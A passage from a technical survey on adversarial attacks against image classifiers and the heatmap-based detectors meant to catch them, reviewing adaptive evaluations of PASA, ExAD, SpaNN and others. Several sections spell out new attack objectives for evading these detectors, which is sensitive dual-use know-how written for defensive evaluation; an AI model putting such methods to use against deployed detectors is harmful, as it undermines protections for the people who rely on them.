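Some researchers see the same sensitivity as an advantage. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that SHAP scores shifted under FGSM, and shifted further under PGD, even when the model's AUC stayed within a few percentage points of its clean-data value. It suggests that changes in explanations written by a language model could serve as an early warning, since they often appeared before any large drop in AUC. Such a warning could help someone who monitors a system over time and investigates when the average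 shifts. But a detector has to judge each input separately, and an explanation that changes before the prediction does will sometimes lead it to reject an input that the model classified correctly.

An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues need no modification for this, since they already keep the correct label while changing the heatmap as much as possible. An attacker could disrupt a system by submitting many such images, leaving its operators to review the rejections. If the operators responded by raising the threshold, joint attacks would become easier, because a heatmap could look less normal and still pass.

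## What adaptive evaluations have measured

Bhusal and colleagues are among the few designers of heatmap detectors who have attacked their own detector, PASA, and published the scores. Their attack lowered its AUC from 0.98 to 0.69, which they regard as a good result for the defence. But the attack did not target the quantities that PASA measures, and one that did could lower the AUC further.

### PASA's two noise statistics

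PASA adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the input and measures two changes:

$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x + \eta) - Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|m(x + \eta) - m(x)\|_1$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the list of logits, the classifier's raw class scores, and $m(x)$ is the integrated-gradients heatmap. Each statistic sums the absolute changes. For example, if noise moves the logits from (6, 2, 1) to (5, 2.5, 1), $\delta_1$ is 1.5. The thresholds come from 5,000 clean images.

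Noise affects attacked images more than clean ones on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so on those three datasets PASA has to treat unusually stable images as suspicious. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that noise affects clean photographs more because they lie near the boundaries between classes, while attacked ones lie far from the training data.

The PASA paper calls its detector unsupervised because setting the thresholds requires only clean images. But the amount of noise for each dataset was chosen by checking which level detected attacks best, so the design still depends on attacked examples. The paper is also unclear about the decision rule. It first says that PASA rejects an input if either statistic fails its test, and later that PASA accepts an input if either statistic passes. An attacker would have to make both statistics pass under the first rule but only one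 under the second.

The two statistics overlap. For a network with one layer, $f(x) = h(w^\top x)$, integrated gradients with baseline $x'$ has a closed form:

$$m_i(x) = \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\,\frac{(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i}{\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,w_j}$$

The heatmap gives each pixel a share of the change in the score, so noise that moves the score also tends to move the heatmap. Deeper networks don't follow this formula, but the experiments suggest some redundancy there too. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the heatmap statistic alone did almost as well as the two statistics combined. On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than either one alone.

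These are the average AUCs over 14 ordinary attack settings. MagNet is a detector that reconstructs images with an autoencoder. U-LOO is a simplified ML-LOO that applies one threshold to the IQR of an integrated-gradients heatmap. TWS (*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*) is another noise-based detector.

| Dataset and classifier | PASA, average | PASA, range | Best rival, average |
|---|---|---|---|
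| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.99 | 0.94 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.79 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.75 to 0.98 | 0.79 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.77 (MagNet) |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.51 to 0.99 | 0.48 (TWS) |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.37 to 0.98 | 0.47 (U-LOO) |

PASA works best against large perturbations. At a 1% false-positive rate on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it detected only 12.8% of PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, but all of them with a budget of 64/255 (a quarter of the brightness range). Its AUC against PGD with an L2 budget was only 0.59.

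### The designers' attack on PASA

For the adaptive test, Bhusal and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 ResNet and an L∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. They made 1,000 adversarial images with each of three objectives. The first adds a heatmap term to the prediction loss, as in ADV²:

$$\ell_{\text{prd}} + c\,\|m(x) - m(x_0)\|_2$$

The second attack instead adds a logit term, $\|Z(x) - Z(x_0)\|_2$, and the third uses both terms. In all three, $x_0$ is the clean original. The attacks that involve the heatmap start from the output of ordinary PGD.

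| Attack | Wrong label | PASA's AUC | Average L2 change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100% | 0.98 | 2.6 | 0.065 |
| Match the heatmap | 100% | 0.75 | 2.8 | 26.21 |
| Match the logits | 100% | 0.76 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| Match both | 100% | 0.69 | 2.7 | 28.33 |

PASA's designers conclude that it remains competitive against a fully informed attacker and that evading it takes considerable effort. The heatmap attack reached an average IoU of only 43% with the clean heatmap, which they argue leaves a difference PASA can use. In support, they cite a theorem by Boopathy and colleagues and a finding by ExAD's designers that integrated gradients is harder to manipulate than some other methods.

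Computing time is a weak defense, because an attacker who needs only one image can spend 28 seconds on a graphics card matching the heatmap. Matching the logits took a third of a second and did almost as much damage. Since the heatmap statistic accounted for most of the detection on this classifier, the faster attack probably disrupted that statistic too.

The 43% overlap may also reflect a weak attack. Bhusal and colleagues say that integrated gradients is differentiable, but they do not mention smoothing the network's ReLUs when they describe the attack. Without smoothing, much of the gradient needed to steer the heatmap disappears. And in their theorem, Boopathy and colleagues compare an image with its clean original, which PASA does not have.

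They report only AUCs for the adaptive test. If the scores were normally distributed, as in the earlier threshold example, a detector with an AUC of 0.69 would catch about 5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and about 17% at a 5% false-positive rate.

### What that attack left out

PASA measures how much an image's logits and heatmap change when noise is added, but none of the three objectives contains a noise term. An image can have exactly the same logits and heatmap as a clean one and still respond differently to noise. For example, a logit could equal 3 at two inputs but rise by 10 per unit of brightness near the first and stay flat near the second. Adding 0.1 to the brightness as noise would then raise the logit by 1 at the first input and leave it unchanged at the second.

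A more direct attack would optimise the two statistics themselves. On CIFAR-10, where PASA should flag images that respond too little, the attacker could minimise

$$\ell_{\text{prd}} + \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\, \tau_1 - \mathbb{E}_\eta[\delta_1]\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(0,\, \tau_2 - \mathbb{E}_\eta[\delta_2]\big)$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are PASA's thresholds. The expectations are averages over several noise draws, and the second needs a smoothed network. Bhusal and colleagues did not try this. Their 0.69 is therefore an upper limit on PASA's AUC against the best attack with this budget, and the true figure could be much lower.

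The logit attack also has the wrong target, because the clean image's logits give the correct label and matching them works against the prediction loss. If the logits for "dog" and "cat" are (5, 1) on a clean dog photograph, the closest point at which "dog" no longer has the higher logit is (3, 3), a tie. The attack therefore pulls the image towards the boundary between the classes. The logits of a clean cat photograph, perhaps (1, 5), would be a better target because they are normal and give the incorrect label that the attack needs.

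The attack that Bhusal and colleagues say they followed does use an image from another class. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, developed it against *The Odds are Odd*, a detector by Roth and colleagues that is very similar to the logit half of PASA. Let $g(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over some other class, measured in logits. The detector rejects the image if noise shrinks that lead too much:

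$$g(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g(x + \eta)\big] > \tau$$

Made-up numbers show why it catches ordinary attacks:

| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Logits matched to a clean image of another class | 5 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, while Carlini-Wagner stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily reverses the label. Roth and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that averaged over noise, but it still pushed the confidence too high.

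The detector's claimed detection rate for attacks on CIFAR-10 was 71.4% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images match the logits of a clean image from another class, detection fell to 17%, or 10% for a version of the detector with ten sources of noise. They then averaged the matching objective over noise, and detection fell to 0%, while the classifier still misclassified every image.

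Tramèr and colleagues also broke TWS, Hu and colleagues' detector. TWS accepts an image only if its prediction is stable under noise and it is close enough to the decision boundary that an attack can change its label in a few steps. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial image that the classifier labeled with very high confidence, then blended it with the original. They used a binary search to adjust the blend, moving the image closer to the boundary if it was too far away and farther from it if noise changed the prediction. On CIFAR-10, this reduced both the classifier's accuracy and the detection rate to 0%.

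Neither attack involved a heatmap, so PASA's second statistic might resist them. There is much less reason to expect the logit statistic to do so, because a closely related statistic failed so completely.

Bhusal and colleagues also ran the other detectors on the images from their combined attack. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.51 for MagNet and from 0.68 to 0.59 for U-LOO. These results are weak evidence of how well ML-LOO would resist an attack designed against it, because the images targeted PASA and U-LOO lacks the full detector's hidden-neuron heatmaps and trained regression. An attack on the full version would also need to control the spread of scores for those neurons, and an attack on the SHAP detector would need to control the signature given to its network.

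### A patch detector that weakened the attack

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes a detector for adversarial patches. It calls the activations of the classifier's first convolutional layer "saliency", so the detector doesn't use an explanation heatmap in the strict sense. But the activations form a similar grid, and a patch usually creates a dense bright area in it.

Earlier patch detectors used one cutoff for a "bright" activation, so an attacker could learn to keep activations below it. SpaNN uses 20 cutoffs, from 0% to 95% of the highest activation. At each one, it keeps the activations above the cutoff and groups neighbouring ones into clusters. It records the number of bright activations, the number of clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A small neural network then uses the changes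 in these four numbers as the cutoff rises to detect patches.

On ordinary attacks that succeeded with a single patch, SpaNN's accuracy over clean and attacked images ranged from 86% on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, to 99% on CIFAR-10. It also worked against attacks with two or four patches, although it was trained only on single patches.

For the adaptive test, Byrd Victorica and colleagues used a system that finds people in photographs and a patch that hides them from it. They trained patches to minimise

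$$(1 - \gamma)\,\ell_{\text{hide}} + \gamma\,s$$

where $\ell_{\text{hide}}$ is low when the system misses the person and $s$ is SpaNN's suspicion score. They made five patches for each of seven values of γ, from 0 to 0.95. As γ rose, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the patches lost their ability to hide people even faster. They conclude that SpaNN is robust to this attacker.

This could be a real conflict between the attacker's goals, because a patch may need strong activations in the first layer to have any effect. Subramanya and colleagues also found that hiding a patch from Grad-CAM could make the patch less likely to produce a chosen label. But the two curves do not show how often the attack achieved both goals on the same image. If a patch hides people in 40% of images and SpaNN misses it in 40%, the attack could achieve both in anywhere from none to 40% of images.

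Byrd Victorica and colleagues also do not explain how they handled hard cutoffs and cluster counts, which give an attacker no directly usable gradients. They kept the relative weight of the attack's goals fixed throughout each search. A selective or orthogonal update would better test whether those goals conflict.

### What makes an adaptive test convincing

A defence that passes its designers' adaptive test may still be vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and broke or substantially weakened all of them, although almost all had been tested adaptively by their designers. They found that designers often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The test of PASA is an example, since it combines ADV² with a logit-matching attack but includes nothing to counter PASA's noise.

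A convincing attack accounts for every part of the defence that affects the decision, including its randomness. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its designers' main attack left the classifier with 35% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions, accuracy fell to 15%. They advise building the objective around the one or two parts that matter most, rather than adding a term for every component, because simple objectives are easier to optimise and debug. TWS's designers had used four loss terms without tuning their weights, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term had dominated the others.

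The attack's objective also has to match the defence's decision rule. Yin and colleagues built a defence with a separate detector for each class, which accepts an image only if the detector for the *predicted* class scores it highly. Their adaptive attack raised the highest score among all the wrong classes. Suppose the classifier predicts "cat", the cat detector's score is −2 and the truck detector's is 5. The attack does well on its objective, but the defence rejects the image.

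Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time. They made the classifier predict that class, then raised only that class's detector score, and kept the best result across all the classes. The system's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. Rejected attacks counted as successes for the defence, and the detector was allowed 5% false positives.

Evaluations also need to check that the attack has converged. A defence called k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps whenever the set of kept activations changes. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training, using attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step and cut accuracy to 0.16%. On Yin's defence, doubling the steps to 200 and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one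 more percentage point, which gives some reason to believe that their figure is close to the truth. Bhusal and colleagues made a similar check by raising PGD from 40 steps to 100, but only for the ordinary attack, so it doesn't show whether the adaptive attack had converged.

Varying the budget can expose a faulty attack. On MNIST, a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, yet in the original evaluation of one of the thirteen defences, attacks of that size failed to bring accuracy down to 0%. PASA's adaptive test used a single budget, so its attack can't be checked this way.

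Tramèr and colleagues recommend that designers look for the weakest part of each new defence and put most of their effort into attacking it. Researchers cannot turn this advice into an automatic test because, as Tramèr and colleagues argue, someone can build a weak defence that stops any fixed attack.

### Detector-aware tests in 2026

Several 2026 papers test other kinds of detectors against attackers who know about them. The most detailed results come from *Learning to Verify*, in which Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network to check the classifier's predictions. This verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, and the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label.

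The verifier is trained on adaptive attacks. In each training step, a seven-step PGD attack searches for an image that makes the classifier predict a chosen wrong class and makes the verifier stop predicting the true one. The verifier then learns to recover the true label. This attack has a weakness like the one in Yin's test, because a verifier that stops predicting the true class may predict a third class instead of the classifier's wrong one.

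For each attack, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 adversarial images that fooled the classifier. The last column shows how many got past the system at its actual thresholds, which reject about 5% of clean images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Dataset | Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% | Accepted in use |
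|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L∞ | 0.79 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner type, L2 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | PGD, L∞ | 0.81 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner type, L2 | 0.72 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L∞ | 0.80 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | Carlini-Wagner type, L2 | 0.88 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

Two other L∞ attacks gave almost the same results as PGD, so the verifier had not overfit to PGD. But it was trained only on L∞ attacks, and it hardly stopped the L2 attack on two of the three datasets.

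On SVHN, the verifier has an AUC of 0.72 against the L2 attack but detects only 2.4% of attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate, so it flags clean images more often than attacked ones. This can happen when most attacked images look more suspicious than a typical clean image but less suspicious than the few most suspicious clean images, which set the threshold. PASA's AUC of 0.69 could also come with a very low detection rate, in which case the 17% estimate above would be far too high.

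In a second paper, *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) study whether a defender can keep a detector after replacing the classifier. The detector examines relationships between the classifier's inner layers, and a small correction network translates the new classifier's features into a form the old detector can use. They train on ordinary PGD images and evaluate with four detector-aware attacks. Averaged over all settings, the transferred detector had a higher AUC than one trained from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when data were very scarce. These results compare two detectors under the same attacks and do not establish that either is secure.

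*USAD* (2026) tests whether a group of images differs statistically from clean ones. Its adaptive attack raises the classification loss and lowers the same statistic the detector uses. The attack's objective sums the classification loss over all the images but subtracts a single value of the statistic, with no weight to balance them. In a large group the classification loss could dominate, as may have happened with TWS.

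*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies systems that generate video frames of an imagined future and then decide how to act. The attacker changes the input to corrupt those frames. The detector uses the system's own denoising network, which makes unusually large corrections when the frames are unlike those it normally generates. The detector had an AUC of 0.89 against the smallest ordinary attacks and 1.00 against larger ones.

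An attacker who also minimised the detector's score could lower the AUC below 0.5, but only by giving up the corruption. The paper concludes that the two goals are incompatible and that the defence holds. As with SpaNN, the attack combined the goals in a weighted sum, so its failure is evidence that they conflict but does not prove that no input achieves both.

The table compares these results with the tests of heatmap detectors and their relatives:

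| Defence | Ordinary score | Adaptive score | Who ran the attack | What the attack left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASA, CIFAR-10 | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.69 | Its designers | The response to noise |
| U-LOO, CIFAR-10 | AUC 0.68 | AUC 0.59 | Bhusal and colleagues | U-LOO's own score |
| SpaNN, photographs of people | 98% accuracy | Detection falls, but the attack weakens faster | Its designers | Any alternative to a fixed weight |
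| AmI, faces | 94% detected | 0% detected | Carlini | Other values of β |
| *The Odds are Odd*, CIFAR-10 | 71% detected | 0% detected | Tramèr and colleagues | Classifiers with adversarial training |
| Denoiser check, imagined video | AUC up to 1.00 | AUC below 0.5, but the attack loses its effect | Its designers | Any alternative to a weighted sum |

In both cases where a detector fell to 0%, the attackers were not its designers. The choice of defences may partly explain this, but designers also have less reason to keep trying after their first attack on their own detector fails.

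### Checking detector claims against robust classifiers

Readers can judge some detectors without running an attack by using Tramèr's proof, described earlier, which turns a detector that works within distance ε into a slow classifier that is robust within ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a defender can use a classifier that is robust within ε/2 to build a slow detector that works within ε. The detector searches everything within ε/2 of an input and rejects the input if the classifier gives any point there a different label. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image by ε and the detector accepts it with the wrong label. Then every point within ε/2 of the attacked image has that wrong label, including the point halfway back to the clean image. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of the clean image, so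 the robust classifier must label it correctly. The point can't have both labels, so no such attack exists.

Being able to reject inputs doubles the size of perturbation a defence can handle, but does not otherwise make the problem easier. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely fit this pattern. The best robust classifier that Tramèr considered guaranteed 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations up to 4/255, and the best detector guaranteed 37% for perturbations up to 8/255.

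A reader can check a published claim by adding the detector's false-positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's error on clean images. The sum is an upper bound on how often the system would fail if the claim held for every attack. Subtracting the sum from 100% gives the claimed robust accuracy, which the reader can compare with that of the best known classifier at half the perturbation budget.

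In one example, a CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% false-positive rate and missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. Together, these figures amount to a claimed robust accuracy of at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. This was too good to be plausible, even though the designers had run an adaptive attack, because the best classifier reached only 10% even at the smaller budget of 2.

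A slow classifier could be much better than the fast ones people build, but nobody has yet found a way to gain this much robustness from computing time alone. Tramèr argues that the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data, and the construction needs no extra data.

Only two of the 14 detectors passed the check. The heatmap detector of Jha and colleagues passed because its claims were modest. Its ImageNet results implied a robust accuracy of at least 30%, compared with 55% for the best classifier at half the budget. *The Odds are Odd* also passed, with an implied robust accuracy of 66% compared with 79%, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. Passing the check therefore does not show that a detector is robust.

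PASA's ordinary scores would fail Tramèr's check if they held for every attack. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA detected 95.2% of PGD attacks with a budget of 32/255 at a 5% false-positive rate. Even if the classifier were wrong on 10% of clean images, this would imply a robust accuracy of about 80%. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 44%, at less than half that budget (13/255). Bhusal and colleagues do not claim that PASA's ordinary scores hold for every attack, and their own adaptive test shows that the scores do not. The check requires a detection rate at a known false-positive rate, so it cannot be applied to the adaptive AUC of 0.69.

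The figures for the verifier in *Learning to Verify* are much more believable. Its CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong on 7% of clean images, and the system rejects 5.6% of clean images and accepts 57.2% of PGD attacks. These rates imply a robust accuracy of about 30% at a perturbation size of 8/255, far below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at 4/255.

The check does not work for patches, so it cannot help with SpaNN. Its proof assumes that two changes of size ε/2 add up to a change of at most ε. But researchers usually measure a patch by its number of adjoining pixels, and two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one patch of twice the size.

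## Combining explanation methods and hardening the heatmap

The joint attacks described above usually control the heatmap from one explanation method. A defender can compute several heatmaps for each image, so the attacker has to control them all. Alternatively, the defender can keep a single heatmap and use training to make either the heatmap or the detector harder to fool.

### Whether one attack fools several methods

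Zhang and colleagues took images that ADV² had made to fool one explanation method on ResNet and computed their heatmaps with the other methods. The table gives the average difference per pixel from the clean image's heatmap, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Heatmap computed with | Ordinary PGD | Attack on plain gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
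| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Each attack worked well on the explanation method it targeted but helped little against the others. In the twelve combinations of an attack with a method it did not target, the heatmap was closer to the clean one than under PGD in six, further away in five, and the same distance in one. The attack on MASK left the RTS heatmap 0.74 from the original, more than three times as far as PGD did. The attack on CAM transferred best, reducing the RTS distance from 0.22 under PGD to 0.13.

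Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using several explanation methods together, but they warn that different methods can give quite different heatmaps, which makes them hard to combine. They also warn that an attacker who knows about the ensemble can include every method in the attack's objective.

The distances also don't show whether a detector would accept the heatmaps.

### ExAD and its five explanation methods

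ExAD combines LRP, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, gradient times input and pattern attribution, a variant of LRP that also uses patterns learned from data. Vardhan and colleagues also tried the plain gradient, but dropped it because it did badly on validation images. They took the idea of combining methods from software security, where N-variant systems run several versions of a program with different weaknesses, so that an exploit has to work on all of them.

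ExAD uses five explanation methods and has a small detector for each combination of class and method, so ten classes require 50 detectors. If the classifier labels an image "shirt", the five shirt detectors each check one heatmap, and ExAD rejects the image if any of them classifies its heatmap as adversarial. The detectors in ExAD-CNN are networks trained on heatmaps from both clean and adversarial images, while those in ExAD-AE are autoencoders trained only on heatmaps from clean images.

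With this rule, each detector can afford very few false alarms. Vardhan and colleagues set the ExAD-AE thresholds so that no detector rejected more than 0.2% of its validation heatmaps. Five such detectors can reject at most 1% between them, and the rates on test images were indeed below 1%:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without ExAD | 99.15% | 90.68% | 84.54% |
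| Accuracy with ExAD-CNN / ExAD-AE | 98.26% / 98.54% | 89.70% / 89.91% | 83.74% / 83.85% |
| False-positive rate, CNN / AE | 0.90% / 0.62% | 1.08% / 0.85% | 0.95% / 0.82% |
| Lowest detection rate on six ordinary attacks, CNN / AE | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 99% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. The false-positive rates leave out clean images that the classifier got wrong, which are about 15% of clean images on CIFAR-10. If ExAD-CNN also rejected all of those, it would reject about 16% of clean images.

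The detection rates are high, but two of the six attacks used an L∞ budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. ExAD-CNN's performance also depended somewhat on which attacks it was trained on. When Vardhan and colleagues trained it only on the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, its detection rates ranged from 86% to 100%.

### Attacking one method at a time

To test ExAD-CNN against an adaptive attack, Vardhan and colleagues started from images that already fooled the classifier. They chose one explanation method and looked for a clean image of the wrong class whose heatmap passed that method's detector. They then changed the adversarial image to match that heatmap while keeping the classifier's output nearly constant. Following Dombrowski and colleagues, they replaced ReLU with softplus during the search and used the original ReLU network for the final check.

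The ranges below cover the three datasets, and the detection rates are averages over them:

| Method attacked | Attacks that kept the wrong label | Seconds per image | Caught by ExAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 99% | 137 to 169 | 90.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 95% to 97% | 50 to 51 | 91.6% |
| Pattern attribution | 94% to 96% | 58 to 67 | 88.6% |
| Gradient times input | 92% to 95% | 49 to 67 | 98.9% |
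| Integrated gradients | 82% to 94% | 484 to 510 | 99.7% |

A single detector would have failed. The attack on gradient times input cut the detection rate of that method's detector to 19.4%. Some attacks also fooled detectors they did not target. For example, the attack on LRP cut the guided-backpropagation detector's detection rate to 17.8%.

ExAD resisted attack because its five explanation methods fall into two families. LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution tended to fail together, as did integrated gradients and gradient times input. When Vardhan and colleagues attacked either method in the second family, each of the three detectors in the first still caught more than 85% of the images. The five methods therefore protect about as well as two separate checks.

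An attack on one family could affect another more on CIFAR-10, where the attack on pattern attribution also cut the integrated-gradients detector's detection rate to 60%. ExAD as a whole caught 80.7% of the adversarial examples. At that rate, an attacker who can retry with a different target heatmap would have a better than even chance of success within four attempts, if the attempts were independent.

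### Attacking all five methods together

Vardhan and colleagues also tried to attack all five methods at once. One version used a single target heatmap for every method. It fooled detectors in the family that the target came from but had little effect on the other family. The other version gave each method $j$ its own target $m_{t,j}$ and minimised

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\|m_j(x) - m_{t,j}\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2^2$$

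where $x'$ is the ordinary adversarial image. The heatmap losses barely fell, and the search often ran out of memory on the graphics card. Vardhan and colleagues conclude that attacking several methods together is considerably harder, but they acknowledge that better attacks may come.

Part of the difficulty probably comes from this particular objective, which gives all five heatmap losses equal weight although the methods need very different settings. For the single-method attacks, Vardhan and colleagues list a factor of 0.0002 for LRP and 100 billion for the other four. If these are the weights on the heatmap loss, as they appear to be, the LRP term would be far larger than the others in an equally weighted sum.

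An attacker can avoid the memory problem by computing the gradient for one method at a time, freeing the memory after each, and adding the results. This works because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. It takes longer but needs little more memory than attacking the most demanding method alone.

The objective also asks for more than the attacker needs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and ExAD's heatmaps have one score for each. Matching five heatmaps exactly would mean fixing 15,360 numbers by adjusting 3,072. But ExAD checks only whether five detectors accept, so the attacker could instead minimise

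$$\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), t\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \lambda_j \max\big(0,\; s_j(x) - \tau_j\big)$$

where $s_j$ and $\tau_j$ are the suspicion score and threshold of each detector for class $t$. Detectors that already accept the image drop out of the sum. The detectors are ordinary neural networks, so their scores have usable gradients. The attack might still fail, because the heatmaps could conflict in ways that no small change can resolve. Nobody seems to have published a test of it, and no outside group seems to have attacked ExAD.

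The closest evidence comes from *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020), which tests an attack on three explanation methods at once. The defence scales the heatmaps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP to the same total and averages them. The attacker knows this and tries to make the average heatmap look like that of another image while the label stays correct.

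They tested 100 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16. The first two columns of results show how much closer the attack brought the heatmap to its target:

| Heatmap attacked | Rise in correlation | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
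| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average was clearly harder to manipulate, but the attack still changed it a lot. This attack also altered the image less than half as much as any of the others. Rieger and Hansen see the small alteration as further support for averaging, but it could also mean that the attack could have changed the average more by altering the image more. A fairer test would give every attack the same perturbation budget.

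In another test, the attacker tried to remove all the scores from a central square covering a quarter of the image. The square kept 14% of its original share of the average heatmap, compared with 1% to 6% for heatmaps from single methods.

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging with a standard identity. If $m^*$ is a hypothetical true heatmap and $\bar m$ is the average of $J$ heatmaps, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|m_j - m^*\|_2^2 = \|\bar m - m^*\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|m_j - \bar m\|_2^2$$

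Averaging several heatmaps gives a result closer to the truth than the individual heatmaps typically are, by an amount equal to their disagreement. This helps with random errors, which tend to cancel. But an attacker can try to push all the heatmaps in the same direction, and if they become identical, averaging gives no improvement.

### Combining detectors with a random forest

X-Ensemble, by Wang and colleagues, uses five neural networks as sub-detectors. Four take heatmaps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP as input, and the fifth takes the image itself. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, combines their outputs into a decision. The forest's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and Wang and colleagues present this as protection against attacks on the detector.

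The forest makes a direct gradient attack fail, but its only inputs are the outputs of the five networks, all of which have gradients. An attacker could push each output towards its usual value for clean images and check the result with the real forest. The forest would not stop a query-only attack like that of Abdukhamidov and colleagues, because such an attack doesn't use the target's gradients.

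When X-Ensemble flags an image, it erases some of the influential pixels, partly at random, and classifies the image again instead of discarding it. This can restore the correct label of an attacked image, but it can also change the label of a clean one that the detector flagged by mistake. In a preliminary test, erasing the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients left 64% to 67% of attacks working. Wang and colleagues report that X-Ensemble is more accurate than rival defences, including in their white-box setting. The system needs four heatmaps per image. No outside group seems to have attacked it.

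### Training the heatmap to expose attacks

Zhang and colleagues' second proposal is adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), which trains the explanation method on joint attacks. They tested it on RTS, which predicts heatmaps with a neural network. Training alternates between the usual RTS objective and

$$\ell_{\text{aid}} = -\,\big\|g(x_0) - g\big(A(x_0)\big)\big\|_1$$

where $A(x_0)$ is the image that ADV² makes from $x_0$. The loss has a minus sign, so training pushes the clean and attacked heatmaps *apart*.

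After this training, ADV² could no longer make attacked images with normal-looking RTS heatmaps, while the heatmaps of clean images hardly changed. When Zhang and colleagues added enough random noise to make the classifier misclassify 3% or 30% of test images, the new version's heatmaps of the misclassified images also differed from the clean ones much more than ordinary RTS heatmaps did.

AID leaves the classifier unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy, but it requires a joint attack on the training images. Zhang and colleagues normally run 1,200 steps to attack RTS. They did not measure a false-positive rate, because they compared heatmaps without running a detector.

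AID in effect trains the heatmap network to recognise ADV² images, so it may have the same weakness as any detector trained on particular attacks. A defender also can't apply it directly to plain gradients or integrated gradients, because these methods have no parameters to train, and would have to retrain the classifier instead.

### Making heatmaps more stable

Most other proposals try to keep heatmaps the *same* when the image changes slightly. Dombrowski and colleagues suggested replacing ReLU with softplus as a defence too. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound that shows the effect for a network of one layer, $f(x) = h(w^\top x)$. With plain gradient heatmaps,

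$$\|m(x') - m(x)\|_2 \le \Big(\sup_z |h''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|_2^2\;\|x' - x\|_2$$

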